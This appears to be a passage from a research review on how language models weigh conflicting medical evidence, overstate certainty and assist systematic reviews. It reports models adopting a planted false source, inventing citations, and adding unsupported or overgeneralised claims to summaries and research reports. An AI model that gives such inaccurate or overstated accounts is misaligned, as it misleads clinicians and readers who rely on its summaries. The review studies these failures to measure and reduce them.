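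Zhang and colleagues also instructed models in the prompt not to use "quality rankings". They meant outside scores, such as a journal's prestige, but a model could have taken this as an instruction not to weigh the studies at all. When they tested a clearer wording on 100 of the questions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, agreement rose from six questions to nine, which could easily be chance. This model had the lowest score, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger one would respond.

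### Too much commitment or too much hedging?

The two benchmarks penalise opposite errors. In MedEvidence, the correct answer is sometimes "uncertain effect", and models lose points for giving a definite one instead. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, models lose points if they respond to a substantive conflict only by expressing uncertainty. The format may add to the contrast, because MedEvidence requires one label, while Zhang and colleagues allow up to 60 words for the main conclusion, enough to describe both sides.

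A tendency to mostly repeat each study's conclusion could explain much of both results. When the studies reach the same conclusion, a model with this tendency would adopt it even if the pooled data show something else or the studies are too weak to support it. That would explain the errors on chest compressions and school testing. When the studies' conclusions conflict, the model would report the disagreement without settling it.

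Some of DeepSeek V3's answers in MedEvidence fit this account. One question asked whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. None of the three trials found a significant benefit in its main analysis, but a secondary analysis in one of them did. The reviewers concluded that there was no difference, while DeepSeek V3 cited the mixed results and answered "uncertain effect". The account doesn't fit another question, about when to start HIV drugs. One study found no significant difference in the risk of a complication, and another found a higher risk with early treatment. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers were uncertain because there were few cases and the diagnosis was subjective.

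Gumus found that the same four models both overstated and understated the certainty of evidence. When the models had read the Cochrane review, 18% of their answers described the effect more firmly than the review's certainty rating allowed. Most of these models could name the rating correctly but still wrote as if it were higher. When Gumus hid the reviews, the models tended to understate the certainty instead. Of 17 failed answers that two AI models helped to classify, ten gave the evidence a lower certainty than the review had, and two overstated it. Those ten may not have been mistakes, because the models were describing the evidence they could find, which was less than the reviewers had.

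### Is hedging a mistake?

Requiring models to choose between conflicting studies is most justified when one study is plainly better than another. In one of the 780 questions, preliminary evidence conflicts with a randomised trial. Models often mentioned the trial only among the limitations of their answer, so a reader would not learn that it should count for more. A model can pass the benchmark without overstating its confidence if it states a preferred conclusion and then explains why that conclusion might be wrong, much as a Cochrane reviewer might report a likely benefit with low certainty.

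But Cochrane reviewers sometimes conclude that they cannot settle the question, and Deeks and colleagues consider it reasonable not to pool studies whose effects point in opposite directions. If four short abstracts do not settle a dispute, a summary that leaves it open is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues answer this objection by saying that they kept a substantive conflict only if one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example by a randomised trial or a more direct measurement. They accept that other interpretations may have some support in the most contentious cases. If their selection worked, a model that does not pick either conclusion has missed a real difference in the strength of the evidence.

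The reference answers may not always match how the reviewers would have weighed conflicting studies themselves. Software proposed each answer before the reviewers saw it, using a formula that gave original studies a slightly higher starting weight than reviews. The reviewers then judged whether the evidence state was right, whether the answer addressed the question and whether the evidence supported it, answering yes or no to each. When studies conflict, some evidence supports each side, so an answer on either side might pass these checks. The reviewers agreed with each other about 88% of the time, but they were judging proposed answers, so this figure doesn't show how often they would have picked the same side without one.

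At least one reference answer, that a variant of the gene MTHFR raises the risk of colorectal cancer, looks questionable. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that the variant lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review among the abstracts, and was marked wrong. A meta-analysis normally outweighs the individual studies it pools, so Gemini may have had the better answer.

The published counts also suggest that hedging isn't the only problem. When instructed to choose, the models gave 862 answers that agreed with the reference and 815 that took another position supported by an abstract. So when models clearly took a supported side, it was the reviewers' side only 51% of the time. The share was 55% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 45% for GPT-6.1 Terra. If each dispute had just two sides, choosing between them at random would match the reviewers about half the time, more often than any of the eight models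 did.

Training models to commit could therefore raise their scores without improving their judgement, and readers would get confident answers that were wrong about half the time. Either the models are poor at weighing evidence, or the better-supported side is less clear than Zhang and colleagues believe. New experts could help settle which is true by choosing a side from the same abstracts without seeing a proposed answer.

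## Why do models state wrong conclusions with confidence?

Models reach some wrong conclusions because they weigh conflicting studies badly, and others because of what they read. To separate the causes, researchers have varied one thing at a time: which documents a model receives, what order they come in, or whether one of them is false. Models also introduce errors when they restate a finding without its limits.

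### Reading only one side

The dataset *HealthContradict* matches yes-or-no health questions with pairs of web pages that disagree about the answer. One question is whether coffee can help people lose weight. One page recommends green coffee, the other says coffee doesn't work, and the correct answer is yes, based on a meta-analysis. The dataset has 920 pairs of pages but only 81 questions, so its results are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

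*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on the questions. The models answered with no document, with one page, and with both pages in each order. The table shows their average accuracy and calibration error (lower calibration error is better).

| Pages supplied | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
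| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Correct page, then wrong page | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Wrong page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.168 |
| Wrong page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |

When given only the wrong page, the models did worse than a coin toss, so they must usually have adopted the page's answer. In at least about 40% of cases, they answered correctly without any document but incorrectly after reading the page.

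Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident in 80 of its answers, but only 60 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 20 percentage points. It is 65% confident in the other 20, and 13 of those (65%) are right, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. Han and colleagues calculated calibration error this way with ten bands of confidence, measuring confidence as the probability that a model assigned to its answer.

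A calibration error of 0.456 is therefore very large. If the models were overconfident in every band, their average confidence with only the wrong page was about 88%, which is their accuracy plus their calibration error. With only the correct page, it must have been between 86% and 97%. The models were probably almost as confident with the wrong page as with the correct one.

With only the wrong page, confidence did not identify the errors. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. With the correct page, the figure was 81%.

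The instructions explain part of this result. The prompt asked for an answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated the page's answer was following the prompt. Its confidence may have reflected what the page claimed, not whether the claim was true. Many real systems give similar instructions to keep models from relying on memory. These systems are also likely to supply one-sided evidence, because searches find supporting studies far more easily than opposing ones.

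Larger models also followed the wrong page, but to different degrees. In the original *HealthContradict* tests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.5% with no document to 64.5% with only the wrong page, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 80.2% to 42.3%. Both models are now old. Results also depend on the exact set-up. Meditron3-8B, a small model with extra medical training, scored 60.8% with the wrong page in the original tests but 42.8% when Han and colleagues tested it, possibly in part because they sent the prompts as chat messages.

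A model can also keep a wrong answer from memory after reading a correct source. Meditron3-8B kept 38.3% of its initially wrong answers after reading the correct page, and it abandoned 31.9% of its initially right answers after reading the wrong one. *HealthContradict* concludes from these rates that failures are more likely to come from memory than from misleading pages. But the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so across all 920 cases, the wrong page turned a right answer into a wrong one about a quarter of the time, while the model kept a wrong answer despite the correct page only about 7% of the time.

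### The order of the documents

When Han and colleagues reversed the order of the same two pages, between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers changed, depending on the model. All six models did better when the correct page came first, by 11 percentage points on average. The strength of the evidence can't explain these changes, because the evidence was identical.

In other tests, the effect of page order was less consistent. In *HealthContradict*, GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second, but Meditron3-8B scored almost the same either way. A model with one billion parameters did better when the correct page came second. In MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues found no significant effect of order.

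Differences between the tests could explain this. The two pages in a *HealthContradict* pair always disagree, whereas the studies behind a MedEvidence question often don't. The pages also average over 2,300 words, and the models had to answer with a single word, without first working through the evidence. A model that wrote out its reasoning might depend less on which page it read first, but none of these tests shows whether it would.

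### A score that tells a model when to abstain

If confidence doesn't reveal errors, a system needs another way to decide when to withhold an answer. Han and colleagues trained a small statistical model to estimate the risk that an answer is "confidently wrong", meaning that it is wrong but the language model's confidence in it is at least 70%. The small model uses that confidence and the embeddings of the question and documents. Their conflict-aware score is half the language model's confidence minus half the estimated risk.

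Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of two answers, but the estimated risk is 20% for the first and 70% for the second. Their scores are 0.35 and 0.10. A system that answers only its highest-scoring questions would give the first answer before the second.

The score helped most when the system answered few questions. When the system was given only the wrong page and answered about a quarter of the questions, using the score raised accuracy by 33.4 percentage points compared with choosing questions by confidence alone. The gain was 14.4 points when it was given both pages with the wrong one first. When it answered about half the questions, the gains were 20.4 and 10.4 points, respectively. With only the wrong page, accuracy on the most confident quarter of questions was 2.1 points lower than on all of them, so choosing by confidence alone was useless.

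These gains depend on information that a system reading the literature wouldn't have in advance. Han and colleagues trained a separate risk model for each arrangement of pages, so the one for "wrong page only" learned only from cases in which the page was wrong. When the risk model was tested on arrangements it hadn't been trained on, it ranked errors slightly worse than confidence did with only the wrong page, and clearly worse with both pages and the wrong one first.

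The small number of questions may also have helped the risk model. The researchers trained it on 80% of the cases and tested it on the other 20%. Unless they kept all the pairs for a question on the same side of that split, the risk model could have learned which questions a language model tends to get wrong.

### One false source

Research agents can check a doubtful claim by running new searches. *DRNoise* (2026) tests whether they do. Its 100 tasks concern invented business records, and no true document states the answer directly. In one task, the agent has to name the supplier that had a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It can work this out by combining a supplier directory, certificate dates and shipping records. A second chain of payment and gate records leads to the same answer.

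The researchers then added one false document to the collection, in this case a short trade-press review that named another supplier, and changed nothing else. The table shows averages over three runs. The last column covers only the tasks that a model had solved without the false document.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
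|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a different agent program, so the problem was not peculiar to one design.

According to the search logs, GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document and at least one true record in all 100 tasks, but one record was seldom enough to solve a task. When the false document was present, the model searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. It had a complete chain in ten of the 68 tasks in which it switched to the false answer.

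In two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it. In the supplier task, it had also retrieved enough information to identify the right supplier. The three runs were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

Another experiment suggests that stopping too early was the larger problem. When GPT-5.4 was given all the relevant records at once and didn't have to search, it solved all 100 tasks if the false document was left out and 91 if it was included. The model could usually reconcile the records when it had them, but as an agent it often accepted a ready-made answer before collecting them.

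The wording of the instructions made a large difference. A general request to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two versions of a more specific instruction, to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. Those prompts were written with knowledge of the trap, so their scores reflect what the model can do more than what a user would normally get.

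A false source could mislead GPT-5.4 without looking authoritative. The model scored 12 whether the false claim appeared in a trade review or an official audit report, and 35 when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post.

The closest equivalent in science would be a review article that misreports the trials it cites. An agent that accepted its summary would repeat the mistake, even if it could easily find the trial reports by searching. The effect might be smaller in a real literature, because abstracts usually state their conclusions outright. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a true report that gave the answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. Even then, it adopted the false answer in 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false document.

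### Summaries that drop a study's limits

A model can also draw a wrong conclusion when its only source is accurate. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: a statement about a whole group instead of the people studied, a past result restated in the present tense, and a finding turned into a recommendation.

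One trial tested the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. Given once a week at one of two doses, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but did not affect body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood-sugar control in this group. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety.

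Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts in the study contained at least one kind of broad conclusion. Such conclusions were more common in the models' summaries of those abstracts, and asking the models for accuracy usually made them even more common.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
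| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7).

The paper concludes that the Claude models did not share the tendency to overgeneralize, because their results did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of no effect. With the plain request, 40% of its summaries contained a broad conclusion, twice the rate in the abstracts. The published estimates imply an odds ratio of about 2.3, with an interval from 0.95 to 5.5, which is compatible with a large effect.

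A broad conclusion is not always an error. For example, a model summarizing a coffee trial changed the finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats to the present tense, which would mislead few readers. The percentages measure how often the wording became broader, so the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably lower.

Contradiction detection suffers most when a summary omits the population or the dose. Carotid surgery, for example, helps patients with severe narrowing of the artery but appears to harm those with mild narrowing. If a model summarised these findings as "surgery helps" and "surgery harms", a detector that read only the summaries would report a contradiction that the studies do not contain.

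#### From "may" to "is"

The closest thing to a replication is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures certainty instead of breadth. Five models paraphrased single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. GPT-5.4 nano, the most faithful model, changed the level of certainty in 37.5% of its scientific paraphrases, and Llama 3.3 changed it in 64%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

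One radiology report listed lung disease as one of the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. A small Qwen model stated it as the definite cause.

Such changes can build up when a system rewrites text in several steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase, and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The exact rates depend on the judge, because even people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the human consensus more than the average human annotator did.

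The two studies seem to disagree about how to reduce the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found that removing randomness from a model's output, by setting its "temperature" to zero, lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, which is equivalent, made distortion of certainty more common. The studies used different models, tasks and outcomes, so they may not actually conflict, but a low temperature is not a dependable remedy. The effects of prompts also differed. Prompts reduced the distortion of certainty in Belem and colleagues' study without eliminating it, whereas asking for accuracy made conclusions broader in Peters and Chin-Yee's.

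#### Errors that models can recognise

Newer models still overstate what a study covers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six systems, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers. The systems were asked whether anyone had already studied each question, and they could search only earlier papers. In 43 cases, a system described a paper as answering the question or differing from it in just one important respect. An independent check found 34 of these descriptions wrong.

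When the systems checked the papers in a separate session, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. They could evidently recognize the mistakes but did not do so while writing an ordinary answer. GPT-6-Astra carried out the independent check and was also one of the systems under test, which could have biased the result. But when its answers are excluded, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong descriptions.

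In a further experiment, Zyskind used questions that no known paper answered and gave the systems four papers for each. The share of answers that were vague about whether the question was still open fell from 61% to 33% when Zyskind replaced only the closest paper with one on the same general topic. Systems seem to treat a question as partly answered when they are given a closely related paper, even if they say it is open when asked directly.

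These questions ask about novelty, not treatment effects, and most concern machine learning. If the habit carries over to medicine, a model might present a trial in adults as if it settled a question about children. GRADE reviewers would call that evidence indirect and might lower its certainty rating.

### What goes wrong in long research reports

Controlled tests show that something can cause errors, but not how often it does in ordinary use. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for three kinds of error in 100 reports from each of two research systems, one running on GPT-5 and the other on a smaller model, Step-3.5-Flash. A report could contain more than one kind of error.

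| Error | GPT-5 system | Step-3.5-Flash system |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected a contradiction or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Added claims that the sources did not support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the task | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The 10 and 23 are not miss rates for contradictions, because Yu and colleagues do not count how many reports involved conflicting sources, and they group neglected contradictions with reliance on a single source. GPT-5 also judged all the reports, including those from the system it powered. Since the two systems differ in both model and design, the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

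The researchers suggest that neglecting contradictions and inventing support can each lead to the other, but their counts support this for only one system. In the GPT-5 system, nine of the ten reports with a neglected contradiction also contained unsupported claims, compared with 16 of the other 90. In the Step-3.5-Flash system, unsupported claims were common and appeared at almost the same rate in reports with a neglected contradiction (18 of 23) and those without one (62 of 77).

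### Errors that enter the literature

Researchers now use language models to write papers, so some model errors enter the literature that later systems read. Invented citations are the easiest to count because it is possible to check whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints. Some references matched no known paper even before language models became common, usually because of formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since then.

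In 2025, authors added an estimated 147,000 invented references across the four collections studied, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. By August, invented references made up 0.27% of the total in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social-science preprints. They were spread thinly over many papers, so they are hard to catch by rejecting a few bad manuscripts.

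When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints through peer review to publication, 85.3% of the invented references in them remained. Google Scholar also lists a growing number of works that exist only as citations in other papers. An author or program that looks up such a work there may treat the entry as proof that the work exists.

An invented reference contains no results, so it can't directly add a false study to a meta-analysis. But it can make an unsupported claim look established, and other authors may copy it. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for something it does not show is more common and harder to detect, but their audit does not measure this error.

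The literature may also contain less hedging than it used to. According to *SciZoom* (2026), the frequency of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after language models spread, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" barely changed. The timing is consistent with models removing hedges as they edit, but changes in the field or its writing style could also contribute.

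Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which future models learn from today's invented citations. That is plausible, but their audit shows only that the errors enter the literature and persist there. To show that the loop exists, researchers would have to train similar models with and without the contaminated papers and compare their mistakes.

### Proposed causes in training

A common explanation for confident errors is that training rewards confidence. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones, which would teach models to leave out qualifications. They cite earlier studies in which such training increased unwarranted confidence, but they did not vary the training in their own experiment.

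They find some support in ChatGPT-4.5, which overgeneralised less than most of the other new models and was then available only as a research preview. If developers tune a model further before its full release, the preview might have had less of the training that encourages overgeneralising. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, whose training could differ in many other ways. The Claude models were also relatively cautious, which complicates the explanation because Anthropic trains its models on ratings too. Different companies may reward different kinds of answer. To test the explanation directly, researchers could take two copies of one model, reward confident answers in only one, and compare their summaries of the same studies.

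Models may also overrate the credibility of broad claims. In *Generics in science communication*, language models rated scientific conclusions more highly than experts or laypeople did, including broad conclusions that did not specify how many people they applied to. The researchers suggest that this could explain why models overuse such claims in summaries, but they did not test whether lowering a model's ratings would make its summaries more careful. Some of the high ratings may have been right, because DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by pointing to related findings or an established consensus.

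## How accurate are systematic reviews done with language models?

In a systematic review, researchers search databases, screen the records for eligible studies, extract data from each study, assess its risk of bias and, where it makes sense, pool the results. An error at any stage can change the conclusion, and some errors can make studies that agree appear to conflict.

Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues first described otto-SR, a system that uses language models to automate systematic reviews, in June 2025. In the latest version of their study, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, they tested its screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment separately, then used it to redo the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. According to the project's website (Cao, 2025), these results came from models that are no longer new, GPT-4.1 for screening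 and o3-mini-high for extraction.

### Search

In tests up to 2024, chatbots that had to list studies from memory often invented references. Current systems mostly avoid this by choosing studies from database search results.

In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) traced which studies such systems lose, and where. They collected 422 meta-analyses from the Nature Portfolio journals and tested systems on 86 of them. For each meta-analysis, a system received the research question, such as whether continuing antidepressants after remission prevents relapse, and the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. It then had to search 140,585 PubMed records for the articles that the original reviewers had included.

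A keyword search returned 64.6% of the included articles in its top 100 results, and a general dense search returned 77.8%. A dense search trained on other meta-analyses in the collection did best, with 84.2% in the top 100 and 91.7% in the top 200. On average, about 17 of those 200 results were included articles.

Searching all of PubMed would be harder, because it has many more irrelevant records. Some questions were difficult even in the small collection. One was about women's roles in delivering water and sanitation programmes, which article titles seldom mention. The best search for that question found fewer than 30% of the included articles in its top 100 results.

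Xie and colleagues used the original reviewers' lists as the reference standard, so they could not measure how well people search. AI Search Evidence Wiki, a librarian's collection of research on AI search tools, covers comparisons between Elicit, a commercial research assistant, and the searches behind finished reviews. Elicit returned fewer irrelevant studies but missed more relevant ones, and its results varied when people repeated a search. The published tests of otto-SR begin with screening, so they do not test whether a model can replace a human search.

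### Screening

Cao's team tested screening on 32,357 records from five reviews. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for people. Specificity, the share of ineligible records that a screener rejects, was almost the same, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for people. If 50 of 10,000 records were eligible, otto-SR would find 48 of them and people would find 41. Each would also let through about 200 ineligible records.

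The people were "graduate-level human researchers", which could describe either a master's student or an experienced reviewer. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao calls these researchers' method a traditional dual workflow, in which two people normally screen each record.

The reference standard was the decisions that the original reviewers made after reading the full texts. The 81.7% therefore measures how often a second group of people agreed with them about which studies were eligible. Some of the disagreements may have been over how to interpret the criteria, and the original reviewers probably knew their topics better. They may also have missed some eligible studies, in which case otto-SR was marked wrong for including them.

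Other researchers have also measured high sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) tested three older models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the relevant records in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a model screened records for a continually updated review. It missed none of the studies that the reviewers finally included and would have saved them about 80% of the screening work. The researchers in both studies had refined their prompts repeatedly, so a first attempt on a new topic might not do as well.

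#### Why other systems lose half the studies

The systems in MetaSyn lost far more studies at this stage, although they ran on newer models. The table shows the share of the originally included articles that each system found and the share it listed in its final report.

| System | Found by the search | Listed in the report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one prompt | 91.7% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1, one prompt | 91.7% | 51.0% |
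| GPT-5.4, one prompt | 91.7% | 48.4% |
| ProtoMA (GPT-5.4), which screens each record | 79.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-5.4), which searches repeatedly | 72.3% | 30.3% |

In the first three systems, a model read the top 200 titles and abstracts and wrote the whole report in one go. Better search results would barely have helped these systems. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the articles that belonged in the review, it listed only 48.0% of them, and eight of its 86 reports listed none.

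GPT-5.4 evidently didn't judge every record. The reports written from a single prompt listed 10 to 13 articles on average, although the original reviews had included an average of 19.5 from the collection. Xie and colleagues also tried a rule that listed the first 12 search results. When the right articles came first, this rule listed 74.4% of them, while GPT-5.4 listed 48.6% from the same results. A model asked for a report may cite only some representative studies, as an ordinary article would, unless its instructions make it decide on each one.

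This explanation doesn't apply to ProtoMA, which did decide on each record and still rejected about half of the included articles it had found. It may have been too strict at that stage, when it had only titles and abstracts. Human reviewers usually keep a doubtful record until they have read the full text, and otto-SR also screens full texts. ProtoMA also had to write its own eligibility rules, but these may not have been the main problem. When Xie and colleagues withheld the original reviewers' rules from GPT-5.4 in the one-prompt system, the share of articles it listed changed by only one percentage point.

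Since GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4.1, the contrast with otto-SR probably reflects the design of the systems and the choice of reviews more than the models' ability. Different set-ups also omit different studies. Together, the reports from 12 set-ups listed 75.7% of the included articles, compared with 51.2% for the best single set-up.

Missing half the studies can hide a dispute completely. If two of ten eligible studies oppose the rest, and a system has a 50% chance of including each study, it will omit both opposing studies a quarter of the time. The reader would then see only studies that agree.

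The reports written from a single prompt rarely listed made-up articles. On average, at most 0.13 entries per report did not match a record in the collection.

### Data extraction

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research in which about 15% of the data items people extracted from studies contained errors, most of them minor, such as rounding mistakes.

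*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison. In six reviews then in progress, some reviewers extracted data in the usual way, while others checked data that Claude had extracted first. The researchers used three versions of Claude, the latest being 3.5 Sonnet. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced each value compared the results for 9,341 items from 63 studies.

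| | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of required data found (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted data that was right (precision) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

With both methods, most errors were omissions. Starting with Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The published confidence intervals do not overlap, but they understate the uncertainty in the two-point difference in accuracy. They are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, even though items from the same study share the same tables and reviewer.

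The scoring also involved judgement. The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of the items, but their errors add up to only 20%, so two different answers both counted as correct for nearly 3% of the items or more.

Cao's team tested otto-SR's data extraction, without human checking, on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Its accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 79.7% for the graduate-level researchers. Adjudicators, again blinded, first checked the values that the original reviewers had extracted, so the reference standard is more reliable than the one for screening.

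The size of otto-SR's lead is uncertain because its human comparison group did poorly. They made errors in about 20% of the data points, while the people in Gartlehner and colleagues' study made errors in 11%. The two datasets differ in content and scoring, so harder questions may explain part of the difference in error rates. Still, otto-SR's 13-point lead over the people it was compared with doesn't show that it would beat an experienced team by as much.

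### How one error becomes a contradiction

With an accuracy of 93.1% per item, otto-SR would still get at least one number wrong in many trials. To pool trials of a drug that might prevent heart attacks, a reviewer needs four numbers from each trial, which are the number of patients and the number of heart attacks in both the drug group and the placebo group. If errors are independent, all four would be right in 0.931⁴ = 75% of trials for otto-SR and 0.797⁴ = 40% for the people it was compared with. In a meta-analysis of ten trials, the chance that all 40 numbers are right would be 6% for otto-SR and about 1 in 9,000 for the people.

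Real errors tend to cluster, because someone who misreads a table is likely to get several numbers wrong. If every error came in a group of four, otto-SR would get 93% of the trials entirely right and the people would get 80%. The true shares probably lie between these figures and the ones above.

Many wrong numbers also make little difference. If we count only the major errors in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the chance that ten trials contain none is 36% with Claude's help and 33% without it, again assuming independence.

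Swapping the two treatment groups is one of the worst errors. The table uses the two heart-drug trials from the first section, with patient numbers chosen to match their results.

| | Heart attacks, drug | Heart attacks, placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, correct | 169 of 2,000 | 211 of 2,000 | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.97) |
| Trial B, correct | 134 of 2,000 | 158 of 2,000 | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.06) |
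| Trial A, groups swapped | 211 of 2,000 | 169 of 2,000 | 1.25 (1.03 to 1.51) |

With the correct numbers, the trials agree and together show a benefit. After the swap, trial A seems to show that the drug causes heart attacks. The difference between the trials becomes statistically significant (z = 2.6), I² rises from 0% to 85%, and the pooled risk ratio rises from 0.82 to 1.06 (0.91 to 1.22). A system that compared the extracted results would report a contradiction, and a reviewer might look for a difference between the patients to explain it.

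The mistake would not be visible in the extracted data. Every number comes from the trial report, the group sizes are right, and the confidence interval is as wide as before, but the two heart-attack counts are swapped. If the reviewer extracted 40 numbers from ten trials and made no other error, the accuracy would be 95%, higher than otto-SR's average.

### Risk of bias

Assessing bias requires more judgement than copying numbers, and Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) say that assessments tend to vary between reviewers. They also criticise earlier automated methods for relying on hand-written prompts that are hard for other teams to reproduce.

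Cao's team compared otto-SR's assessments of 345 studies with adjudicated versions of the original reviewers' assessments. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

AC2 can be high even when two raters never agree on which studies are flawed. Suppose two people assess 100 trials. Both rate the same 90 as low-risk, and each rates a different five of the other ten as high-risk. They agree on 90% of the trials, and AC2 is 0.89, but kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The two measures differ because raters who call nearly everything low-risk would often agree by luck, and kappa makes a much larger correction for this than AC2 does. Scores as high as 0.98 leave little room for disagreement overall, but if few of the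 trials were at high risk, some of those few could still have been missed.

The team had no human comparison group at this stage, so the scores do not show whether otto-SR is better or worse than people. Evidence on general models is less favourable. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* used data from Cochrane reviews and found that GPT-4o screened abstracts well, but its accuracy in assessing bias varied by source of bias. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, studies have not shown that general-purpose models can assess bias adequately on their own. Combining a model's answers with a person's may help with simple checklists, but the benefit falls sharply when a question depends on context.

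### Pooling, and the 12 Cochrane reviews

Ordinary software can pool the numbers without error once they are in a table. Deciding which results belong together and what the pooled result means is harder. In MedEvidence, which supplied models with the right studies, the best model matched the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time. In MetaSyn, systems had to find the studies themselves. They wrote from abstracts or summaries without calculating a pooled effect, and correctly classified the overall conclusion as positive, negative or mixed in 51% to 62% of the reviews. Systems with better search results did not consistently classify conclusions more accurately.

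otto-SR's last test came closest to a complete review. Cao's team took one issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all, and ran the system on 146,276 records to reproduce and update each review's primary analysis. They ended up with 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had 64. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result, and one lost it.

Cao gives the time as two days and compares it with about 12 years of traditional work. The two jobs are not quite the same, because Cochrane reviewers usually analyse several outcomes, rate the certainty of the evidence and write up the result, whereas the latest version of the study covers only the primary analyses. In that version, two people also verified the data that otto-SR had selected and extracted before the team pooled them, and the two days probably don't include their work. The changed results are therefore evidence of how otto-SR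 performs with human checkers. Cao's conference abstract called the performance "superhuman", a word that the latest version no longer contains.

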